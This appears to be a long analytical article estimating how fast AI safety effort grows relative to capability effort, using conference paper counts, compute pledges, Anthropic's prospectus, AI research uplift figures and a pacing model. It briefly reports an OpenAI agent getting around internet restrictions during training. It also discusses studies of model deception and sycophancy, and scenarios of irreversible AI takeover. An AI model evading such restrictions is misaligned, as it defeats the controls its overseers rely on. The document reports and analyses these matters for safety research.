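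The conference series is closer to the narrow count needed to model loss of human control, but it is the less stable of the two because the number of safety papers more than tripled in 2024. Its growth rate is 149 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 109 percent a year from 2019 to 2025.

### What three companies publish

Some researchers have proposed that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. In January 2026, a small study tried to estimate safety's current share from what companies publish. It used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023.

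A Gemini model from Google used only each publication's title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study counted a publication as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one. It then fitted a curve for each company showing how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

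The fall at Anthropic surprised the study's author, who had expected the company to compare well. But readers on LessWrong soon pointed out that the study's software hadn't searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety posts. One reader listed 15 missing posts and said there were many others. Fifteen is a large addition to a sample of 86, and several of the missing posts date from 2025, so leaving them out could produce a falling trend even if Anthropic's safety work was growing. The author agreed that a new version would need to include them.

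The other objection would remain even with complete data. A commenter pointed out that the leading companies publish safety work more freely than research that would help improve their best models, which they rarely publish. DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences, which makes its safety share look lower than that of a company that works only on language models. The commenter thought the relevant share was safety work as a fraction of all research on the leading language models, and that only private data could provide it. The author had supposed that companies would publish at least their successful results after about six months.

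An invented company shows what selective publication can do:

| | Safety projects | Capability projects | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done each year | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Published in an open year | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Published in a secretive year | 50 | 45 | 53% |

In the open year, the company publishes half of its safety projects and a tenth of its capability projects. In the secretive year, it still publishes half of its safety projects but only a twentieth of its capability projects. Safety's share of publications rises from 36 to 53 percent, although its true share of projects is still 10 percent. The rising trend at OpenAI could be real, or it could come from a similar change in what the company publishes. Secrecy can also lower safety's share of publications if it affects safety work more. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the study's author that getting permission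 to publish had become harder.

Even without secrecy, one publication may represent much more work than another. A post on the front page of OpenAI's website is usually more significant than an entry in DeepMind's index, but the study counts each as one publication. The companies' confidence intervals also overlap or nearly overlap, so the results don't support ranking them.

### From papers to effort

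Papers are a product of research, and their number can grow much faster than the workforce. Between 2022 and 2025, safety papers at the three conferences multiplied by 15.5, while the number of technical staff at safety organisations roughly doubled. Staff didn't become nearly eight times as productive. Most of the new papers came from people outside those organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of the 954 that the project could check had one. (The project estimates that it missed about 10 percent of links to organisations.)

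Some of those outside authors may have moved into safety from capability research, and others may have relabelled work they were already doing. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can't reliably tell the two groups apart.

Unpublished capability research matters more for the break-even ratio. At the conferences, papers outside the safety category grew by 27 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, a logarithmic rate of 0.242, compared with 0.736 for safety papers. If those papers were a fair sample of capability effort, the ratio would be 0.33, even lower than ETO's 0.56. But when researchers publish a shrinking fraction of their capability work, the number of papers grows more slowly than the work does.

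Capability effort could have grown as fast as safety effort without this showing in the paper counts, if a shrinking fraction of capability work was published. Assuming the published fraction of safety work stayed constant, the published fraction of capability work would have had to fall by 39 percent a year, to about a twentieth of its starting level, for capability effort to have grown as fast as safety papers at the conferences. With ETO's figures for 2017 to 2022, it would have had to fall by only 12 percent a year, or by about half over the five years.

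A fall to a twentieth is hard to believe for AI research as a whole, because most of it comes from universities that want to publish. Published safety research has therefore almost certainly grown faster than AI research in general. But the capability effort that matters most in a race model is at a few leading companies, where a fall of that size is possible. A company can stop publishing its best methods within a year or two, and its capability effort could then grow as fast as its spending on chips while its published capability research shrinks.

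## Counting compute, from the 20 percent pledge to company accounts

Counting compute captures capability research that a count of papers misses, because a company can keep its best methods unpublished but still needs chips to develop them. Companies and researchers have also used shares of compute or research budgets to say how much safety work there should be.

### A fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023

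In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pledged computing power for the work. Gan describes the pledge as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. The words "to date" limit the pledge to a share of what the company had in July 2023. OpenAI has bought far more compute since, so a pledge of "20 percent of OpenAI's compute" would have been much larger.

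Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 compute and left it with the team for four years, while its total compute tripled every year:

| Date | Total compute | Pledged compute | Pledge as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |
| July 2027 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.2% |

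Over the four years, the team would have had about 1.1 percent of the company's compute. If OpenAI instead meant the 20 percent as a total to spread evenly over the four years, each of these shares is a quarter as large.

OpenAI grew faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The H100 is a common unit for comparing AI chips of different makes and ages. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips, which is 5 percent of the total a year later and 1.2 percent after two years. "Secured" might cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even if the company had already secured everything it was running at the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be 80,000 chips, or less than 5 percent of what it had at the end of 2025.

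In a race model, a pledge of a fixed amount raises the level of safety effort but not its growth rate. To keep a 20 percent share of a total that triples every year, OpenAI would have had to triple the team's compute every year too.

The team apparently didn't get even the fixed amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year into the four-year pledge. Without an official figure for the compute the team received, a modeller can't treat the pledge as a measurement of safety effort.

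### A third of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This funding would grow with the budget, so safety's share wouldn't shrink over time as it did under OpenAI's pledge.

The proposal also uses a different total, the research budget, which includes salaries as well as compute and leaves out the chips that serve customers. If a company uses half of its compute for research, a third of that half is about 17 percent of all its compute, which is less than the 20 percent in OpenAI's pledge. Because the proposal includes "ethical use," a company could also meet the target partly with work on fairness or privacy that the narrow count excludes.

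Moving to a third would make safety effort grow faster only while the share was rising. After that, the break-even ratio would be 1, as with any constant share. The company would still have more safety research at every date than under the old share, which could matter a great deal over a few years.

### What grows 3.3 times a year

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that total AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is an increase of 230 percent a year, or a logarithmic rate of 1.19.

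The introduction to the report's research chapter describes this as the computing power behind notable AI models, which is misleading. The data cover the total capacity of AI chips from the major designers, including Nvidia, Google and Amazon, regardless of their use, and include chips not yet switched on. Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

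Stanford HAI infers the quarterly figures from revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The data for designers other than Nvidia and Google start only in 2024, so some of the growth in that year comes from wider coverage.

| Third quarter | Total capacity, in millions of H100s | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.04 | |
| 2024 | 4.98 | 4.8 times |
| 2025 | 16.54 | 3.3 times |

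The total for the last quarter of 2025 is only 3 percent above the previous quarter's. Epoch AI estimates about 20 million for the same date, so the data for the last quarter are probably incomplete and the 17.1 million figure is probably too low.

The 3.3 figure also describes a stock of chips, so it isn't directly comparable to the growth of yearly safety grants. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

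The leading developers' computing power is growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's rose about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's probably rose faster still. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute in operation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent. So the world growth figure of 3.3 is too low for these companies' recent growth.

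But AI companies' compute can't outgrow the world total indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. A growth rate from 2023 to 2025 may therefore work reasonably well in a model of the next two years but poorly over ten.

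### Research, customers and staff

A company's total compute doesn't show how much goes to research. Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars, with shares of total spending in brackets.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
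|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | counted under "other" | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | 2,900 (30%) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The Anthropic column is less reliable because it rests on press reports of the company's projections from December 2025. The figure for customer compute, for instance, comes from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on revenue of $4.5 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion as the cost of serving customers.

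MiniMax spent three times as much on research compute as on all its staff, and Z.ai spent two and a half times as much. A headcount therefore leaves out most of these companies' research spending. It could also give the wrong figure for safety's share of research. If safety researchers make up a tenth of a company's researchers but each gets half as much compute as a capability researcher, safety's share of research compute is about 5 percent.

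Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The two estimates may not be fully comparable, but they suggest how far growth in total compute can overstate growth in research compute. If OpenAI's total compute quadrupled while the research share fell by that much, its research compute grew only by a factor of about 2.7.

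Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is harder because they account differently for models that customers use through a partner such as Microsoft or Amazon. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute used to run these models, while OpenAI, before 2026, took a fifth of the revenue and paid for none of the compute. Epoch AI thinks including this compute might add about 25 percent to OpenAI's total. Nearly all of it serves customers, so adding it would lower the research share of OpenAI's 2025 compute from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

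### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published much better figures on 26 October 2026, when it filed the prospectus that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Gan reports that Anthropic describes its compute there as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes a similar phrase, "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the pool.

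The accounts do limit how much of the compute spending could have gone to serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers cost at most $2.38 billion of that, or 27 percent, so at least 73 percent went to other uses. For 2025 as a whole, Gan calculates that share as at least 62 percent, close to the 60 percent for research in Epoch AI's earlier breakdown.

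That 73 percent includes use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by people who don't pay and by Anthropic's own staff, so not all of it is capability effort. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use. That remainder still includes safety research, and probably some office work with Claude that is neither safety nor capability work.

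The comparison with a year earlier is more useful for a race model. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 284% |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 | 133% |
| Everything else, at least | 1.31 | 6.57 | 402% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 394% |

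Anthropic's total compute spending nearly quadrupled, but its spending on compute that didn't serve paying customers grew fivefold. Total compute therefore understates the growth of research at Anthropic, though it seems to have overstated that growth at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025. A modeller who applies a single growth rate for total compute to both companies could underestimate research growth at Anthropic and overestimate it at OpenAI.

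(These figures don't adjust for the falling price of computing power. Anthropic also buys some compute at short notice, which costs more, so a fivefold rise in spending doesn't translate neatly into a particular rise in computing power.)

Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic sells less compute than its customers would buy. The company says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, yet it keeps most of that capacity for other uses. It could therefore give research less compute without leaving chips idle.

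Some of the compute that serves customers may contribute to capability effort elsewhere. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. The article suggests that these customers probably include other AI companies training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's accounts treat the compute used for this as customer service, but in a model of the whole race it is a small addition to rivals' research.

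### One week of safety compute

The prospectus doesn't give safety's share of the pool. Gan cites a separate Anthropic estimate that safety accounted for about 6 percent of the company's research compute during one week of 2026. It appears to be the only figure of its kind from any leading developer.

If the week was typical, and if all compute not used to serve paying customers counts as research, Anthropic's safety research used at most about $390 million of compute in the first half of 2026, or about 4 percent of the company's total. At that rate, Anthropic would be spending up to $790 million a year on safety compute. All the funders in Manifund's list gave $566 million in 2025, so grant totals may leave out more than half of safety spending.

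A single week is weak evidence, though. One large safety experiment that week could have raised the safety share well above its usual level, and a large training run could have lowered it. Anthropic also relied on best-effort labels, so the result depends on how it labelled projects that fit both categories, such as instruction-following.

One week also gives no growth rate. Suppose that Anthropic's research compute grew fivefold in a year and that safety's share ended at 6 percent. The growth of safety compute then depends entirely on where the share started:

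| Safety's share a year earlier (invented) | Growth of safety compute | Growth of capability compute | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 times | 4.8 times | 0.7 |
| 6% | 5 times | 5 times | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3 times | 5.2 times | 1.5 |

Shares of 3, 6 and 10 percent would look similarly small to an outsider, but the resulting ratios fall on both sides of 1. In all three cases safety compute at least triples in a year, while technical safety staff grows by roughly 30 percent. Even if the lowest share is right, each safety researcher has much more computing power than a year ago, so headcount is a poor measure of what the teams can do.

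Suppose a company moves towards the one-third proposal by raising safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 33 percent over three years, while the total quadruples every year. By the same arithmetic, safety compute would have to grow about sevenfold each year. Capability compute would still grow about 3.6 times a year, so the company would give safety a large share of its new chips without taking away any that it already used for capability. The break-even ratio would be about 0.65 during those three years and 1 afterwards.

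Outsiders may find it difficult to check such a share. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or serving users, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. An auditor could probably confirm the 73 percent from bills and usage records, but would need to look at what each experiment was for to confirm the 6 percent.

### Effort that changes within weeks

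Companies can't quickly change their total compute. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that it can't cancel most of its largest contracts. Its compute bill still rose by 64 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, from $3.39 billion to $5.56 billion, as capacity it had ordered arrived and it rented more. One deal can also move compute between companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. At the end of 2025, xAI had the equivalent of perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100s in total.

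A company can change how it uses its pool much faster, as the training pauses of 2026 showed. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The two-week pause applied to training that prepared its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

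OpenAI's next pause was much broader. In September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It planned to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

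Even a complete two-week stop would barely change a yearly growth rate. Suppose a company's capability compute quadruples each year, and one August it halts all capability work for two weeks. Its effort falls by about half that month but by only about 4 percent over the year, so the growth rate is 283 percent instead of 300. That difference is negligible in a model that covers several decades, but if the model covers the last few months before a dangerous system arrives, two weeks could be a noticeable part of the time available.

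The real pauses were partial, and it's unclear how much they reduced capability effort. A company with one pool of chips can move a paused project's share to another training run, to customers or to safety research. Only some of these choices reduce capability effort, and only the last adds to safety effort. The company's accounts won't show which it chose, because it pays for rented chips whether or not it trains on them. The company also keeps getting new chips during a pause. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it has about 5 percent more after two weeks and can resume faster than before.

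Safety effort can fall during a pause as well. OpenAI's September pause included evaluations, some of which test whether a model is dangerous, and Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations in the summer. Researchers who study the newest models can't do much of their work while those models are switched off. So a pause raises safety's share of research compute only if the company gives its safety researchers chips and a model they can safely study while training is on hold.

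## Counting research done by AI systems, 2025 and 2026

Some of the chips in a company's research pool now run AI agents. These are copies of a model that write code, run experiments and read the results, often with little supervision. If ten safety researchers get twice as much done this year because agents write their code, a headcount still shows no growth.

Counting each agent as a person would overstate research effort. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is nearly three times the combined staff of the four companies in Bloomberg's count. But one agent may spend two minutes on a small fix, and an engineer who splits a job among ten agents doesn't gain the equivalent of ten researchers. A race model needs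 an estimate of how much more research gets done because the agents exist.

### Human effort times an uplift factor

Let H be human effort. Let U be the uplift factor, meaning the amount of research people do with AI divided by the amount the same people would do without it. Effective effort is then

E = H × U

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

growth of E = growth of H + growth of U

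where all three are logarithmic growth rates. Only a rising uplift factor adds to growth. A team whose agents made it five times as productive last year and five times as productive this year has grown only as fast as its staff.

If AI helps both sides equally and the uplift factor grows at rate u, capability effort grows at m + u and safety effort at n + u. The difference between these rates is still m − n, but the break-even ratio becomes (m + u) / (n + u), which moves closer to 1 as u increases.

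The table uses the earlier example, in which safety staff grow by 20 percent a year and capability staff by 40 percent. The uplift factors are invented, and each starts at 1.

| Uplift after one year | Growth of safety effort | Growth of capability effort | Difference | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.336 | 0.154 | 1.85 |
| 2 for both | 0.875 | 1.030 | 0.154 | 1.18 |
| 2 for capability, 1.3 for safety | 0.445 | 1.030 | 0.585 | 2.32 |
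| 2 for safety, 1.3 for capability | 0.875 | 0.599 | −0.277 | 0.68 |

If these rates continue, and growth in safety effort is as effective as growth in capability effort, hazard rises by 17 percent a year with either no uplift or equal uplift. It rises by 79 percent a year if capability research gets more uplift, and falls by 24 percent a year if safety research gets more.

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the yearly change in hazard stays the same only when growth in safety effort and growth in capability effort are equally effective. If safety effort is twice as effective, hazard falls by 3 percent a year without AI help and by 51 percent with it. If capability effort is twice as effective, hazard rises by 63 percent a year without AI help and by 227 percent with it. The unmeasured elasticities therefore matter more with AI help.

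The formula applies to human effort. Research compute already includes the chips that run the agents, so a modeller who measures effort in compute and then multiplies by an uplift factor may count the agents twice.

### Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work

Anthropic published the most detailed company figures in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company used internal records, such as Slack messages, to build a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

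At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures would be too high if the models overrate their contribution.

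To convert the rise from 1 to 26 percent into an uplift factor, a modeller has to guess how much human time each level saves. Suppose that 26 percent of the work is at AL4 and takes a tenth of the human time it used to, 64 percent is at AL3, and the remaining 10 percent is below AL3 and takes as long as before. If AL3 work takes half the time it used to, the whole job takes 45 percent of the original time, and the uplift factor is about 2.2. If AL3 saves only a tenth of the time, the factor is about 1.4, and the index is compatible with either value.

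Work that AI doesn't speed up also limits total research output. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's reported growth in code output doesn't imply an equal rise in what researchers achieve. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

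### Has development sped up?

Another approach is to measure how fast the models improve, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic has set a threshold for this. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

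METR investigated that claim inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and reached a different conclusion. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

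METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic's speed doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a rough uplift factor of 1.7. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration gives uplift factors of 1.2 to 2.1.

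The 1.7-fold uplift is in output. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so that λ is 0.5, producing 1.7 times as much takes about 2.9 times the effective effort. By either measure, AI may have increased Anthropic's capability effort in a year by more than the 30 to 40 percent that one commenter guessed for growth in capability staff across the field.

Readers have good reason to treat the estimate cautiously. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's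 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

By contrast, Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speed-up in AI capability as of August, according to the think tank IFP. One likely reason for the difference is that METR could see scores for models Anthropic hadn't released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that those of the internal models rule this out.

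Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is still in dispute. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it has. If the threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, a factor of 1.7 falls slightly short, but the shortfall is well within the margin of error. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

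Staff give much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this very little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions. If the 12-fold estimate were right, the company would be getting about twice the progress from 12 times the labour, which is possible if experiments have to wait for chips. More likely, people are bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.

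### Safety research with a score to improve

METR's estimate concerns capability. The best evidence on safety comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who tested in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* whether agents could do one kind of alignment research. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with a user's false belief, and complying with a disguised harmful request.

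For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and had another copy of Claude check the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and received scores on several safety tests. The agents could see one another's results before trying again. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen.

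For comparison, the team recruited 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. They contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips they trained on. Each human idea cost up to $1,200.

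Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas many times after seeing a score and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which made the human result easy to beat. A fairer comparison would give people the same tests and the same two days.

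The 6.4 hours also exclude the work of choosing the failures and building reliable tests, which people would still have to do for a new failure. The uplift factor for the whole project would therefore be much lower than for the search alone.

In a further trial, the team used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of agent work, the trained model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures in the study, so the scores don't show that 60 hours of agent work can replace most of a company's safety training.

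IFP reports an earlier comparison in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open safety problem over five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the researchers by 23 percent. Two people are too few to estimate an uplift factor, but the result is consistent with the larger study.

### Research without a score

The same model did much worse when it had no number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an agent running Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and further credits for chips. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

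The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had suggested directions much like those in the original papers, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When other AI systems criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction.

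Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and got similar results. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were low enough that a milder reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

If these results hold more widely, the uplift factor depends on how much of a field's work has a score. Much capability research does, because a team can check whether a change makes training faster or raises a test result. Some safety research does too, as the ten failures show. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment also includes important tasks where people can't reliably tell good work from bad. Agents could then produce convincing results with errors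 that nobody notices, and a company might wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. In the hazard formula, safety effort would then grow without matching growth in safety knowledge.

Chen and colleagues have a related worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took about half an hour. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and agents could test far fewer fixes for those.

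### One week's split between safety and capability

No published source divides AI systems' research into safety and capability work, or gives separate uplift factors for the two. The closest is the one-week estimate for 13 to 20 July, which put safety at about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute and about 12 percent of its compute for AI-driven research. According to the Business Times, Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the safety shares may be too low.

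Together, the two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed the 6 percent that safety received in total. They also imply that AI-driven work used about twice as large a share of safety compute as of capability compute.

This is weak evidence that safety research gains more from AI. Safety teams may give agents many small experiments while people run the largest training runs themselves, which would produce the same percentages even if AI helped both kinds of research equally. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without using much compute, Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*.

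A modeller therefore has a rough uplift factor for capability at one company but has to assume one for safety. If capability's factor rises from 1 to 1.7 in a year, while safety staff grow by 20 percent and capability staff by 40 percent as before, safety's factor would have to reach about 2 to bring the break-even ratio down to 1. If it reached only 1.2, the ratio would be about 2.4.

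## Pacing models built on compute shares, 2026

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, or deliberately moderating how fast companies develop more capable AI systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require. In August the AI Futures Project followed with proposals that the United States could carry out alone. The economist Li Gan then built several of these proposals into a mathematical model. The model represents safety effort as the share of a company's compute devoted to safety, a quantity outsiders have begun to estimate.

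### Minimum shares for customers and safety

One proposal would require a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The company would keep earning money from its existing models while it developed new ones more slowly. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that the AI Futures Project wouldn't mind much if a company spent that whole share on capability research instead, and would rise to 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety results.

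Companies would have to publish the code and results of this safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals how a model is built. The group chose this rule because auditors can check whether work is public more easily than whether it counts as safety. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies may keep their newest methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest models.

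The group also suggests temporarily halting improvements to the most capable models and barring companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. In the long term, it prefers that the government cap the risk from each company, as estimated by outside assessors, at a level such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with example figures for the takeoff period, the months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap lowers the chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group also thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It has no data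 behind the risk figures and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

### Gan's equations

Gan developed the model in preprints of October and November 2026. In it, a single company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at this speed:

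dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The term φ(F) increases with F because better models help more with research. The exponent ε describes how much extra compute speeds up the work. Gan sets it at 0.5, so halving the share cuts the speed to 71 percent of what it was. That delays the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, because total compute keeps growing.

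Safety knowledge, S, grows at this speed:

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s/s0)^α

Here s is the share of compute in safety research and s0 is the share at the start. At the starting share, y equals 1 and the company gains σ of knowledge each month. The fraction ψ of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just by watching its models in use. The exponent α sets how quickly returns to extra safety compute diminish. (Gan's φ and α have different meanings from the φ and α in the growth models.)

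Knowledge then reduces the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

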